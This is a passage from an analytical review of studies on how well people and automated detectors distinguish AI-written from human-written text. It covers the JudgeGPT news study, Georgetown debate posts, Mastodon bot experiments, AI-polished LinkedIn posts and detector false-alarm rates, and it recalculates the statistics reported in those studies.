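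All 13 models are now several generations old. The newest, Llama 3, dates from April 2024, whereas the models in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) include Gemini 4, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Today's models follow detailed style instructions far better than Llama 3 could, so a determined user could probably now exceed 62%. It is harder to predict from this study how their writing would fare without such instructions, because GPT-4 did worse than Phi-2.

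## The JudgeGPT study of news texts

In a series of papers from 2026, Alexander Loth, Martin Kappes and Marc-Oliver Pahl report a study in which a model wrote almost all the texts. This imbalance limits most of their conclusions about whether readers can recognise AI writing. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, showed each participant equal numbers of human-written and model-written items.

The JudgeGPT website shows visitors short news texts in English, French, German or Spanish, each with three sliders. The first runs from "definitely human generated" to "definitely machine generated" and the second from "definitely legit news" to "definitely fake news". On the third, readers rate how well they know the topic. Because the first two sliders are separate, readers can rate a text as machine-written without also rating it as fake. A companion program, RogueGPT, has language models write the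 machine-generated texts in various journalistic styles, and the human texts come from news outlets and fake-news databases.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reported the first results in January. Loth and colleagues followed with *Can Humans Tell?* in April and *Interrupting the Chain* in August.

| | Participants | Judgements | Judgements per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
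| January | 154 | 918 | 6.0 |
| April | 1,054 | 2,318 | 2.2 |
| August | 504 | 2,438 | 4.8 |

The April paper reports fewer judgements than its design should have produced. If 1,054 people had each judged at least five texts, as required, there would be more than 5,000 judgements. The count of people may include visitors who judged few or no texts. The April and August papers cite the same archived dataset, so the August paper is not an independent replication.

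### About 46 judgements of human texts

In April, Loth and colleagues found no significant difference between readers' average source ratings for human and AI texts (Cohen's d = 0.04). Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations and is roughly comparable to the d' in earlier sections.

About 98% of the items were AI-written, so someone who answered "machine" every time would have scored about 98%. Comparing the average ratings of human and AI texts avoids this problem, but all the participants together made only about 46 judgements of human texts. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.29 in each direction, however many judgements there are of AI texts.

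The estimate of 0.04 also looks too small. With groups this unequal, the test statistic behind it, t = 0.87, corresponds to a d of about 0.13. It would correspond to 0.04 if half the judgements had been of human texts. Given the margin of error around 0.13, an unbiased reader's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 58%. Clark and colleagues' participants scored 57.9% on GPT-2, which is usually taken as a modest ability to spot it. The April data are therefore consistent with both guessing and a modest ability.

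### Six models, and a seventh that disappeared

Loth and colleagues say that readers couldn't tell human writing from the output of any of the six models tested, including small ones that anyone can download. But each comparison uses the same few dozen judgements of human texts.

The data are much better suited to comparing the models, and readers did rate some models' texts as more machine-like than others'. In the August results, where 0 means "definitely human" and 1 "definitely machine", average ratings ran from 0.463 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.545 for Google's Gemma-7b, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or twice the recalculated gap between human and AI texts. But the ranking was unstable. In January, readers had rated GPT-3.5-turbo the second most machine-like of seven models, at 0.548.

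Loth and colleagues argue that ratings so close to the midpoint show how unreliable human detection is. Whether the ratings show this depends on how readers rated the human texts, as with the humanness scores in the Turing Institute study.

In the January results, readers rated GPT-4 at 0.200, far more human than the next model at 0.442. Loth and colleagues called this a "fluency trap", in which smooth prose gets past readers' usual checks on where a text came from. By August, GPT-4 was missing from the comparison. The six remaining models account for 2,355 of the 2,438 judgements, which leaves 83 for GPT-4 and all the human texts combined. The GPT-4 result therefore probably rests on a few dozen judgements at most.

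### Why 58.4% is close to random answering

*Interrupting the Chain* reports that readers correctly identified 58.4% of AI content, which Loth and colleagues describe as near the chance level of 50%. This figure is a hit rate reported without a false-alarm rate, and random answers in this study would not produce 50%.

The supplement to the January paper lists seven values for the source slider: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The value 0.5 means "no choice", but in August Loth and colleagues counted every score of 0.5 or more as "machine". Under that rule, a reader who makes no choice about an AI text is marked correct, and one who picks a value at random is marked correct four times in seven (57%).

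The 58.4% also does not match the paper's own subtotals. Readers recognised 58.6% of false AI texts and 44.6% of true ones, which average 58.4% only if about one AI text in 70 was true. When Loth and colleagues split the judgements into a faster and a slower half, readers identified the source correctly in 47.8% and 56.4% of cases, an average of about 52%. The figures for false and true AI texts would also average 52% if slightly under half of the texts were true, and the truth scores imply almost the same mix. The gap between false and true texts is therefore probably more reliable than the 58.4%, and overall accuracy may be nearer 52%.

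### Falsity as a sign of a machine

The 14-point gap between false and true AI texts may arise because people take falsity as a sign of a machine. They can't tell who wrote a text, so they may judge whether the story sounds right instead, and move the source slider towards "machine" if it sounds wrong. This rule has some basis, since language models are known for making things up, but it leads people to miss accurate AI texts and attribute human falsehoods to machines.

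Some other results fit this reading. Readers judged truth better than source, so they had some basis for their truth ratings. In January, Loth and colleagues also found a sceptical group of readers who tended to rate texts as both machine-written and fake, and a trusting group who tended to rate them as human and legitimate. Putting both sliders on one screen may have encouraged matching answers.

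The gap could also come from readers reacting to the writing style. A model told to invent a scandal may produce vaguer or more sensational prose than one told to report a real event.

JudgeGPT has too few human texts to separate these explanations. The Zurich readers suspected AI more often when a tweet was false, even if a person had written it, which supports the idea that readers take falsity as a sign of AI. But that effect was about half as large as the JudgeGPT gap.

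In a stronger test, researchers would show everyone the same report, tell a random half that fact-checkers had confirmed it and the other half that fact-checkers had refuted it, and then ask whether a human or an AI wrote it. Any difference beyond chance between the two groups' answers would have to come from what readers believed about the report's truth.

One small experiment found a pattern in the opposite direction. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave each of 99 Polish students one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. Students recognised AI involvement most often in the accurate dialogue (69.7%), slightly less often in a highly pseudoscientific one (66.7%), and least often in a moderately pseudoscientific one (48.5%). The researchers suggest that precise, evidence-based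 language may sound mechanical. But the differences were not statistically significant, and because there was only one dialogue of each kind, a quirk of a single text could have produced them.

### Does familiarity with fake news help?

In January, Loth and colleagues reported that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged both source (a correlation of 0.35) and truth (0.29) more accurately. They suggested that exposure trains people to detect it. In August they found that familiarity was correlated with more suspicion of machine authorship (0.20) but had almost no connection with accuracy (below 0.12). *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an overview of research on AI and misinformation, gives the August view. *The Indistinguishability Threshold* (Loth, 2026), a summary of Loth's doctoral work, puts accuracy at about 50% regardless of digital literacy.

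The January result may reflect suspicion rather than skill. The figure's caption refers to correlations with "judgment scores", which suggests slider positions. If so, the result shows only that people familiar with fake news answered "machine" and "fake" more often. When nearly every text is machine-written, people who habitually answer "machine" are usually right, even if they can't tell the difference.

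The April paper does not settle the matter. Its abstract reports the same correlation of 0.35 but attributes it to "domain expertise". It also repeats January's correlation of −0.10 between political orientation and accuracy, which it describes as non-significant (p = 0.12). That p-value fits a sample of about 240 people. With 1,054 people, a correlation of that size would be clearly significant, so these correlations probably come from a much smaller group than the headline number.

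### Speed and fatigue

Readers took a median of 34 seconds per text. Those who took longer were right more often about the source (56.4% against 47.8%) and about whether the text was true (74.1% against 67.3%). Loth and colleagues present this result as exploratory and suggest that platforms could add a short pause before people reshare a post.

Readers set their own pace, so careful people or easier texts could explain the difference. The result for source is especially hard to interpret because, with so few human texts, it mostly means that slower readers answered "machine" more often. The result for truth is more promising because there were many true and many false texts. An experiment that randomly assigned readers to pause could show whether pausing helps.

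Accuracy in detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten responses to 60.9% over responses 21 to 30, while accuracy in identifying the source stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues attribute the fall to fatigue, again as an exploratory result, and speculate that a large volume of posts could tire readers. But few participants judged that many texts. If each of the 504 judged at least one, at most 96 could have judged 21 or more, and those people may differ from the rest.

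Readers may also have become more willing to accept any story as true, without becoming worse at telling true from false. In the January data, ratings on the truth slider drifted towards "legit" late in the session. Such a shift would make readers miss more fake news but judge more true stories correctly. If fatigue is the cause, accuracy on true stories should fall as well.

Source ratings fell early in the session, which means they moved toward "human". Because almost all the texts were AI-written, this shows that participants made more mistakes, though Loth and colleagues also saw the fall as a sign of learning in January.

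This is odd if readers were getting feedback. Loth writes in *JudgeGPT & RogueGPT*, an undated description of the site, that participants see the true source and the name of the model after each answer. Attentive readers could have learned within a few texts that "machine" was nearly always correct. The January paper also mentions immediate feedback, though it is unclear whether all participants received it. If they did, the hit rates partly reflect what people had learned about the site. Loth now counts 222 human-sourced texts in a collection of 2,663, or about 8%, which is still far from an even mix.

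### Provenance instead of detection by users

In January, Loth and colleagues called reliance on users' vigilance "a failed policy" and asked for mandatory provenance data, citing the GPT-4 rating of 0.200. In August they were more cautious, recommending provenance data, pauses before resharing, and lessons in when to doubt one's own confidence, all as ideas that still need testing.

Their premise that readers cannot tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text may well be right for untrained readers looking at a single short text, but the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments with enough human writing for a comparison, such as the one in Zurich. The JudgeGPT data add little to that evidence. The study also did not test the remedy, provenance information, because it did not compare readers who had it with readers who did not.

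Provenance data would help people with the source slider but not the truth slider, a limit that Loth and colleagues acknowledge and call the "validity gap". Knowing the origin may not change what people believe, either. In the dialogue study by Rządeczka and colleagues, students who recognised AI gave about the same credibility ratings as students who thought two humans were talking (4.11 and 4.18 on a seven-point scale). An explicit label may have more effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that such a label made even true headlines seem less accurate.

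In the JudgeGPT data, readers mistook 55% of the accurate AI-written texts for human writing, and 41% of the false ones. If accurate and false AI texts were equally common, reliable provenance data would therefore correct more mistakes about the accurate ones.

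## Posts about the 2024 US presidential debate

JudgeGPT had almost no human texts to compare with its AI texts, but a team at Georgetown University used 696 posts that social media users had written about the 2024 US presidential debate, along with 1,690 AI-generated imitations. The researchers showed 1,122 people pairs of one real post and one imitation and asked which the AI had probably written. People chose correctly in 58.6% of comparisons. The study appeared in *PNAS* on 23 November 2026, and Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), a news agency report published on a Peruvian site, outlines its two experiments.

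These human posts make a better comparison than those in the Turing Institute study, which researchers wrote in imitation of partisan voters. There are also too many for one or two odd posts to produce the result, as two tweets about masks may have done in the Zurich study. But all the posts concern one event, and participants judged whether a human or an AI wrote them, not whether they were true. Many posts about a debate are opinions or jokes, so the study tests whether people recognise AI in political talk generally, rather than in fake news specifically.

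Every pair contained one AI post, so a tendency to answer "human" could not raise or lower anyone's score. The 58.6% figure is therefore easier to interpret than a hit rate or a humanness score, but it isn't directly comparable with accuracy on single posts.

### From pairs to single posts

Signal detection theory provides a conversion. Someone who sees a pair picks the post that seems more machine-like, and goes wrong only when the human post happens to seem more so. The difference between the impressions that the two posts leave averages d'. Its standard deviation is √2, because both posts contribute their own scatter. So

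share correct in pairs = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Working backwards from the result:

d' = √2 × z(0.586) = 1.414 × 0.217 ≈ 0.31

With a single post there is nothing to compare it with. The best that an unbiased reader can do is to answer "AI" whenever the impression lies above the midpoint between the averages for human and AI posts, which is d'/2 away from each:

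share correct one at a time = Φ(d' / 2) = Φ(0.154) ≈ 56%

The same formulas put some of the other experiments on a common scale. For the GPT-2 texts, the conversion assumes readers without a bias.

| Experiment | Measured score | d' | One at a time | In pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate posts | 58.6% in pairs | 0.31 | 56% | 59% |
| Czech passages, no feedback | 55.4% in pairs | 0.19 | 54% | 55% |
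| Czech passages, with feedback | 65.1% in pairs | 0.55 | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 texts (Clark and colleagues) | 57.9% one at a time | 0.40 | 58% | 61% |
| AI-altered LinkedIn posts | 63% one at a time | 0.68 | 63% | 68% |

A d' of 0.31 is of little practical use. On a feed where one post in ten is AI-written, an unbiased reader with that sensitivity would judge about 45 of every 100 posts to be AI-written, and only about six of those judgments would be correct.

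The conversion treats all readers as equally skilled, but an average can hide large differences between them. If one person in six always chose correctly and everyone else guessed at random, the overall score would also be about 58%. In SMC España's collection of expert reactions to the study, *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, mentions that how difficult people found the task varied with their personal traits and with the model that wrote the post. In the Turing Institute study, by contrast, traits such as age and politics made only a small difference.

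### Platform and tone

Participants identified whether a human or an AI wrote a post more accurately when it came from TikTok and less accurately when it came from X. They also tended to think that humans wrote the negative posts and AI wrote the positive ones.

Both patterns have parallels in the texts themselves. In *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had nine freely downloadable models reply to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a program to distinguish those replies from what the users had written. The program was least accurate on X and most accurate on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues suggest that some platforms have a more distinctive style, or that the models were trained on less of their text. Either could be true of TikTok, which they did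 not include.

Toxicity was among the most useful signs on all three platforms. Models trained to follow instructions wrote much less abuse than real users did. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found a similar pattern in 82,076 misleading posts flagged through Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. The AI-generated posts tended to be more positive than the rest.

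So the participants' rule about tone has some basis, and it could account for their whole score. Suppose that 60% of the human posts and 43% of the AI posts were negative. A reader who picked the more positive post in each pair as the AI one, and guessed when the tone was the same, would be right in 58.5% of comparisons.

Treating angry posts as more likely to be human than cheerful ones is a poor defence against propaganda. Anyone can ask a model for an angry post, which will then pass as human more easily. Real voters who are pleased with how their candidate did will look suspicious.

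### Gayo-Avello's objections

Gayo-Avello calls the work reasonably systematic but not rigorous enough on several points. He thinks the most important problem is that the researchers assumed the posts they collected were written by humans. Some may have come from automated accounts or from people who had used a chatbot, so the researchers could be certain of authorship only for the AI post in each pair.

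He particularly criticizes the use of Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated, and cites three papers on its errors. Botometer uses an account's last 200 tweets and other tweets that mention it, and its scores can shift, especially for very active accounts. Because it analyzes tweets, it would not help with the TikTok posts. Even a perfect bot detector would not flag a real person who pastes in text from ChatGPT.

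It is reasonable to object that some of the "human" debate posts may have been written by AI, but the resulting error is probably small. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that a tool from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, flagged over 18% of the social media posts it had scanned since mid-July 2026. That figure comes from a vendor, and the share was probably lower in 2024. If 18% of the "human" debate posts were AI-written, nearly one pair in five would have contained two AI posts, and participants could only have guessed which one counted as correct. They would then have needed about 60.5% accuracy on the genuine pairs to reach 58.6% overall, so correcting the error would make people look slightly better at the task.

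Older posts would avoid the problem. Posts about the 2016 debates, for example, predate any model that could have written them convincingly.

Gayo-Avello also argues that the finding about human readers is unnecessary if the conclusion is that platforms need automatic filters. E-mail services filter spam because it is a nuisance, even though most people can recognise it. He is right about filters, which exist to spare people from seeing unwanted content. The finding about readers matters more for origin labels, which would be redundant if people could already recognise AI posts.

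He adds that he does not understand why AI-written texts should threaten democracy if human-written ones do not. According to Crónica Viva, the researchers started from the premise that AI can mass-produce political messages that resemble people's own. That is a reasonable answer, but it concerns the volume of messages, and an experiment with pairs of posts cannot measure the effect of volume.

His last complaint about the argument for filters is that the researchers tested automatic detection rather naively, by asking a language model whether a human had written a text. Purpose-built detectors are the obvious alternative, but Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* that these also produce considerable false positives on social media posts.

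### Who is the bot on Mastodon?

Using a social platform is quite different from judging pairs of posts in a survey. For *LLMs Among Us*, University of Notre Dame researchers had people and bots talk to one another on Mastodon, an open-source social network, without telling the participants how many of each there were. Thirty-six people took part, along with 30 bots that combined ten invented personas with three models: GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the experiment ran in three four-day rounds, and participants were wrong about who was a bot 58% of the time.

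The participants' 58% error rate may not be worse than guessing, because guessing would not necessarily produce a 50% error rate here. Bots wrote 2,566 responses and people wrote 459, so about 85% came from bots. In Zurich, readers called 60% of false tweets human, whoever had written them. If participants on Mastodon had the same habit, they would have been wrong about 57% of the responses, assuming they judged bot and human responses roughly in proportion to their numbers. If they instead judged each account once, the same habit would have made them wrong about 49% of the time. An error rate of 58% would then suggest that they were misreading the signs that distinguish bots from people, but the evidence would be weak with only 36 participants.

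The average bot wrote about 86 responses and the average person about 13, which gave participants a clue that the text of a single post cannot provide. However, the researchers also gave the people personas to play, written like the bots' instructions. People playing a persona may sound less natural than people arguing for their own beliefs, so the human accounts may have been harder to recognise as human than ordinary users would be.

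*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,095 people that reused these conversations. Each person read two threads, with the first five responses in each, and ticked every response that seemed to come from a bot. They were right 42% of the time, the same as the people who had taken part in the conversations. This is weak evidence that talking to an account doesn't help to identify it. The survey drew on the same bot-heavy material and counted unticked responses as "human", so anyone who ticked only the obvious cases would have missed most of the bots.

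People in the survey also reported feeling less comfortable while reading responses they believed were from bots. Radivojevic and colleagues interpret this as an "uncanny valley" in text, like the unease that almost-human robots cause. They infer that people can sense something wrong with AI text even when they fail to identify it. But people reported their comfort after deciding which responses were from bots, so the belief may have caused the discomfort. Supporting the inference would require showing that people felt less comfortable with AI responses they mistook for human than with real human ones.

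Paul Brenner, one of the researchers, recommends education, national legislation and policies for validating social media accounts. Because the experiment was about accounts, validation fits it better than a label on each post would. Validation could show that a real person runs an account, but not whether that person wrote the posts.

### Drafted by a person, polished by a model

Many people write a rough post and ask a chatbot to improve it, which makes the result awkward to classify as either human or AI. Thomas Joos and three colleagues at the University of Zurich studied such posts in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They avoided the problem that Gayo-Avello raises by starting from six LinkedIn posts written before 2020. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3, reworked each post under four instructions, producing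 48 altered versions. Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts, one at a time, and rated how strongly they agreed that a human had written each one without any AI.

Counting "don't know" as a wrong answer, participants were right about the originals 67.3% of the time and about the altered posts 43.0% of the time. d' is about 0.68 if the "don't know" answers are excluded, and about 0.60 if they are split evenly between "human" and "AI". So these participants were better at noticing that a model had polished a human draft than the Georgetown participants were at recognising posts that a model had written entirely.

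The models' different tasks may explain this unexpected result. The debate posts were meant to pass for ordinary users' posts, whereas on LinkedIn the models were used to improve existing text, which left signs of their use. On average, the altered versions had 42% more words than the originals, 92% more paragraphs and nearly twice as many special characters. Each participant's three altered posts also came from the same model under the same instruction, which made its patterns easier to notice.

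| Instruction to the model | Altered posts called AI |
|---|---|
| "Refine this post" | 38.7% |
| Refine it to fit LinkedIn | 41.1% |
| Refine it to fit LinkedIn, but don't sound like AI | 44.6% |
| Refine it to fit LinkedIn and add a new idea | 48.6% |

Asking the model not to sound like AI did not help. Participants also recognised Claude's versions more often (48.9%) than Gemma's (37.2%), even though Gemma had made the posts' sentiment 29% more positive and Claude only 2%. On LinkedIn, where cheerfulness is normal, something other than tone must have made Claude's versions recognisable. Joos and colleagues suggest it was their more polished style. With only six original posts, all of these differences could partly reflect the particular posts used.

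The instruction to add an idea matters most for fake news because it lets the model add something the author never said or checked. Participants rated these posts 0.23 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale than posts the model had only refined, although alteration overall made almost no difference to trust (0.016 points). An author who asks for a livelier post may therefore publish an invented detail under a real name, and readers may find the post more convincing because of it.

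Joos and colleagues propose four stages of AI involvement: using a model only to brainstorm, having it rework the form of a draft, letting it add content, and having it write the whole post from a brief instruction. The Georgetown experiment compared posts from the last stage with posts that were supposed to involve no AI. Its 58.6% result is weak evidence about the posts in between, which may include much of what people now publish.

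The number of posts counted as AI-written depends on how mixed text is classified. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used a commercial detector to classify campaign websites, e-mails and posts on X as "AI", "Human" or "Mixed", and counted "Mixed" as AI. That is reasonable for finding any detectable use of AI, but it puts a candidate's own statement with a few sentences rewritten by AI in the same category as one that a model wrote from scratch. Platforms have to make the same choice when they label posts. Labels on every post that a model has touched will appear on corrected grammar as well as invented news, but labelling only posts that a model wrote entirely will miss false details that a model added to somebody's draft.

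## Practised readers and automatic detectors

When readers score about 50%, either AI text has no usable signs or readers are looking for the wrong ones. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) provides good evidence for the second explanation. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions like those on job, dating and holiday-rental sites were written by humans or language models. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time but agreed with one another more often than guessing would produce, so they must have been following shared rules.

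### The cues that ordinary readers use

To find those rules, Jakesch and his colleagues compared features of the texts with readers' answers, and then with the texts' true origin.

| Feature | Readers took it as a sign of | It was actually a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words, rare word pairs | AI | A person |
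| First-person pronouns, family topics | A person | Neither |

The good cues and the bad ones roughly cancelled out. The researchers also asked a separate group of 1,300 people whether the texts were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. Classifying a text as AI-written if at least a third of its raters called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers who judged the source directly. The rule had a slight advantage because it pooled two or three people's opinions of each text. Still, people could see signs of AI that they did not use properly when asked who wrote a text.

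In three further experiments, the researchers used a program to select AI-written texts that readers were likely to think a person had written. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts that were. The Turing Institute study found the same above-human effect, which misleading cues explain here.

### Differences between readers

Some people do much better than average. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 187 people on texts from social media and blogs. They recognised 53% of the AI texts and 61% of the human ones, with an average d' of 0.40. The best tenth were right more than 70% of the time, each with a d' above 1.

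Participants who did better on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also better at identifying the source, which suggests that high scores were not just luck. Empathy made no difference. Simply seeing a lot of online text doesn't seem to help either. In an exploratory analysis, heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing.

The same people identified the human comment 78% of the time when they saw human and AI social media comments side by side. If each choice was between two comments, a d' of 0.40 would give only 61% under the formula from the previous section, and 78% requires a d' of about 1.1. The side-by-side format therefore can't explain the result alone, and the comments themselves must have been easier to tell apart. The Georgetown participants did much worse with pairs of debate posts, so a short text can be easy or hard to identify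 depending on how well the model imitates people.

Average accuracy is still often near chance in newer research. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above 50%. In one, 576 people judged Hungarian stories and were right 66% of the time. In the other, people warned beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not. That study had only 21 participants, but the difference is relevant to social platforms because most of them don't tell people to look for AI, as most experiments do.

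The review is much less informative about skilled readers. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged. By that method, even two readers who got every text right would have a confidence interval extending down to 34%. As a result, a study in the review whose two raters identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy does not count as clearly above chance.

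### Five people who write with chatbots

The best evidence on skilled readers also comes from a very small group. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, for *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. The researchers took non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. The freelancers read one article at a time, judged whether a person or a model had written it, and explained each decision in a paragraph.

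All nine readers read a first set of 30 articles by humans and 30 by GPT-4o. Four never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. The other five often used them for writing or editing.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not write with chatbots | 56.7% | 52.5% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Five who often did | 92.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 3.3 |

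The four were guessing, but they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the other group's 4.39.

The five frequent users then read four more sets, bringing their total to 300 articles, half of them written by AI. The later sets included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In two of the sets, the researchers had altered the AI text to avoid detection. The five readers' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro article that they took for human-written.

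No single reader was that good. Over all 300 articles, the five had balanced accuracies between 79% and 96%, averaging about 91%. The weakest recognised only five of the 30 unaltered o1-pro articles, because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but the other four readers outvoted these mistakes. Jakesch and his colleagues had identified contractions as a misleading cue years earlier.

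The five practised readers cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the four inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. Sentence structure came next (36%), including lists of exactly three items, followed by grammar (25%). The inexperienced readers thought correct grammar suggested a human writer, whereas the five knew that human articles contain more small errors. The five also noticed safe, unsurprising writing (24%) and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike (22%). Only one of them noticed the invented names, although the name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

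These habits sometimes led readers to mistake a journalist's article for AI writing, typically when it contained a word like "delve". They also go out of date quickly, since a new model may overuse different words. One of the five, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, detected 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's.

The annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* did almost as well, so Russell and colleagues' five readers are not entirely exceptional. But results from five people cannot show that using chatbots caused their skill. They worked as writers and editors, and close attention to prose may matter as much as familiarity with AI. They also earned $2 per article and had to justify every answer, unlike people scrolling through a feed. Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, and they say human review cannot keep up with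 the volume of an online forum.

### Can ordinary readers learn?

In one experiment, Jakesch and his colleagues told participants immediately after each answer whether it was right, but accuracy was only 51.2%. Paying people for correct answers didn't help either (51.6%). Feedback worked better in the later Czech experiment with GPT-4o, where it raised accuracy by about ten points.

The two results are compatible. The Czech participants could compare two passages directly, and GPT-4o may have had a more consistent style for them to learn. Even after improving, they did far worse than Russell and colleagues' five readers, who had received no feedback in the study. People who write with a chatbot may have been getting a kind of feedback for months, because they always know which sentences the chatbot wrote. Social media users see AI text without knowing it, so they can't learn which stylistic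 features come from AI.

A platform could teach its users to look for a few reliable signs, but the evidence so far supports only modest gains from short training. The platform would also have to keep updating the lessons.

### What detectors find

Programs can detect AI writing from signs that readers are unlikely to count. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, compared 100 comments that Japanese citizens had submitted to the government with 350 imitations by seven AI systems. Their program measured how often each text used small grammatical words, punctuation marks, and certain sequences of word types. It classified 449 of the 450 texts correctly, while 403 people who judged a selection of them did poorly. This is strong evidence that measurable differences exist, but a program trained on one narrow kind of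 text may do worse on others.

Commercial detectors learn from a much wider range of examples. In Russell and colleagues' test, the best of them, Pangram, caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Freely available detectors did much worse. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether each article was AI-written. With the instructions that worked best, it caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones.

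Newer models have closed that gap. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, researchers collected 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including news, essays, fiction and academic writing. They gave language models one document at a time, with the same written instructions and no web access, and compared their answers with those from the latest version of Pangram.

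| Detector | Fully AI-written texts caught | Human-written English texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Asking a language model whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which Gayo-Avello called the naive method, worked poorly in 2024. With the best models of late 2026, it works as well as a specialised detector, at least on documents like these, which averaged 751 words.

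Detection rates are lower for text that a model has rewritten or polished for a person. The three best language models in the table recognised between 81% and 83% of it as AI prose. This is partly because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose, and in the lightest edits of one dataset the model had typically changed 2% of the words. They did not score Pangram on these texts because it uses a different definition.

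Results also varied more on fresh news. The researchers tested 1,000 articles from November 2026, using Pangram's classifications as the standard because nobody knew whether a human or an AI had written each article. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78% of the articles that Pangram classified as AI-written. The leading models wrongly flagged, by that standard, between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of these disagreements may be Pangram's errors, and one of the researchers works for Pangram.

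The false-alarm rates in the table also exclude non-English texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI texts in a non-English test, and a freely available detector caught 36%.

### A million wrong flags a day

If people write 100 million posts a day on a platform and its detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will wrongly flag a million posts a day. If each post comes from a different person, the platform will publicly mislabel a million people a day as having used AI. Someone who posts once a day would have a 97% chance of at least one false flag within a year, if the errors fell at random.

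Detectors' errors may not be random. Schnell describes a test of seven older detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged 18 of them. A detector with a low average error rate can therefore still have a high error rate for people who write in a particular way.

Current detectors have false-alarm rates far below 1% on many long texts, but small tests cannot establish this. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no mistakes on 200 human texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still get all 200 right about one time in 20. The table applies the same reasoning to other tests of Pangram, giving the highest false-alarm rate reasonably consistent with each result.

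| Human texts in the test | Wrongly flagged | Highest plausible rate | Wrong flags per 100 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 magazine and news articles | 3 | 5% | 5 million |
| 200 assorted texts | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5 million |
| 9,687 assorted English documents | 0 | 0.03% | 31,000 |
| 20,100 older web pages | 2 | 0.03% | 31,000 |

The last row comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which used the pages as a control because they should contain almost no AI text. A freely available detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about 8%, so a platform's choice of detector matters.

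The number of false alarms also depends on what a platform counts as AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled them "AI". But GPTZero's false alarms increased about tenfold when the count also included "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts. A platform that wants to label every post written or edited with AI would have to accept more false alarms.

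### Posts of 20 to 50 words

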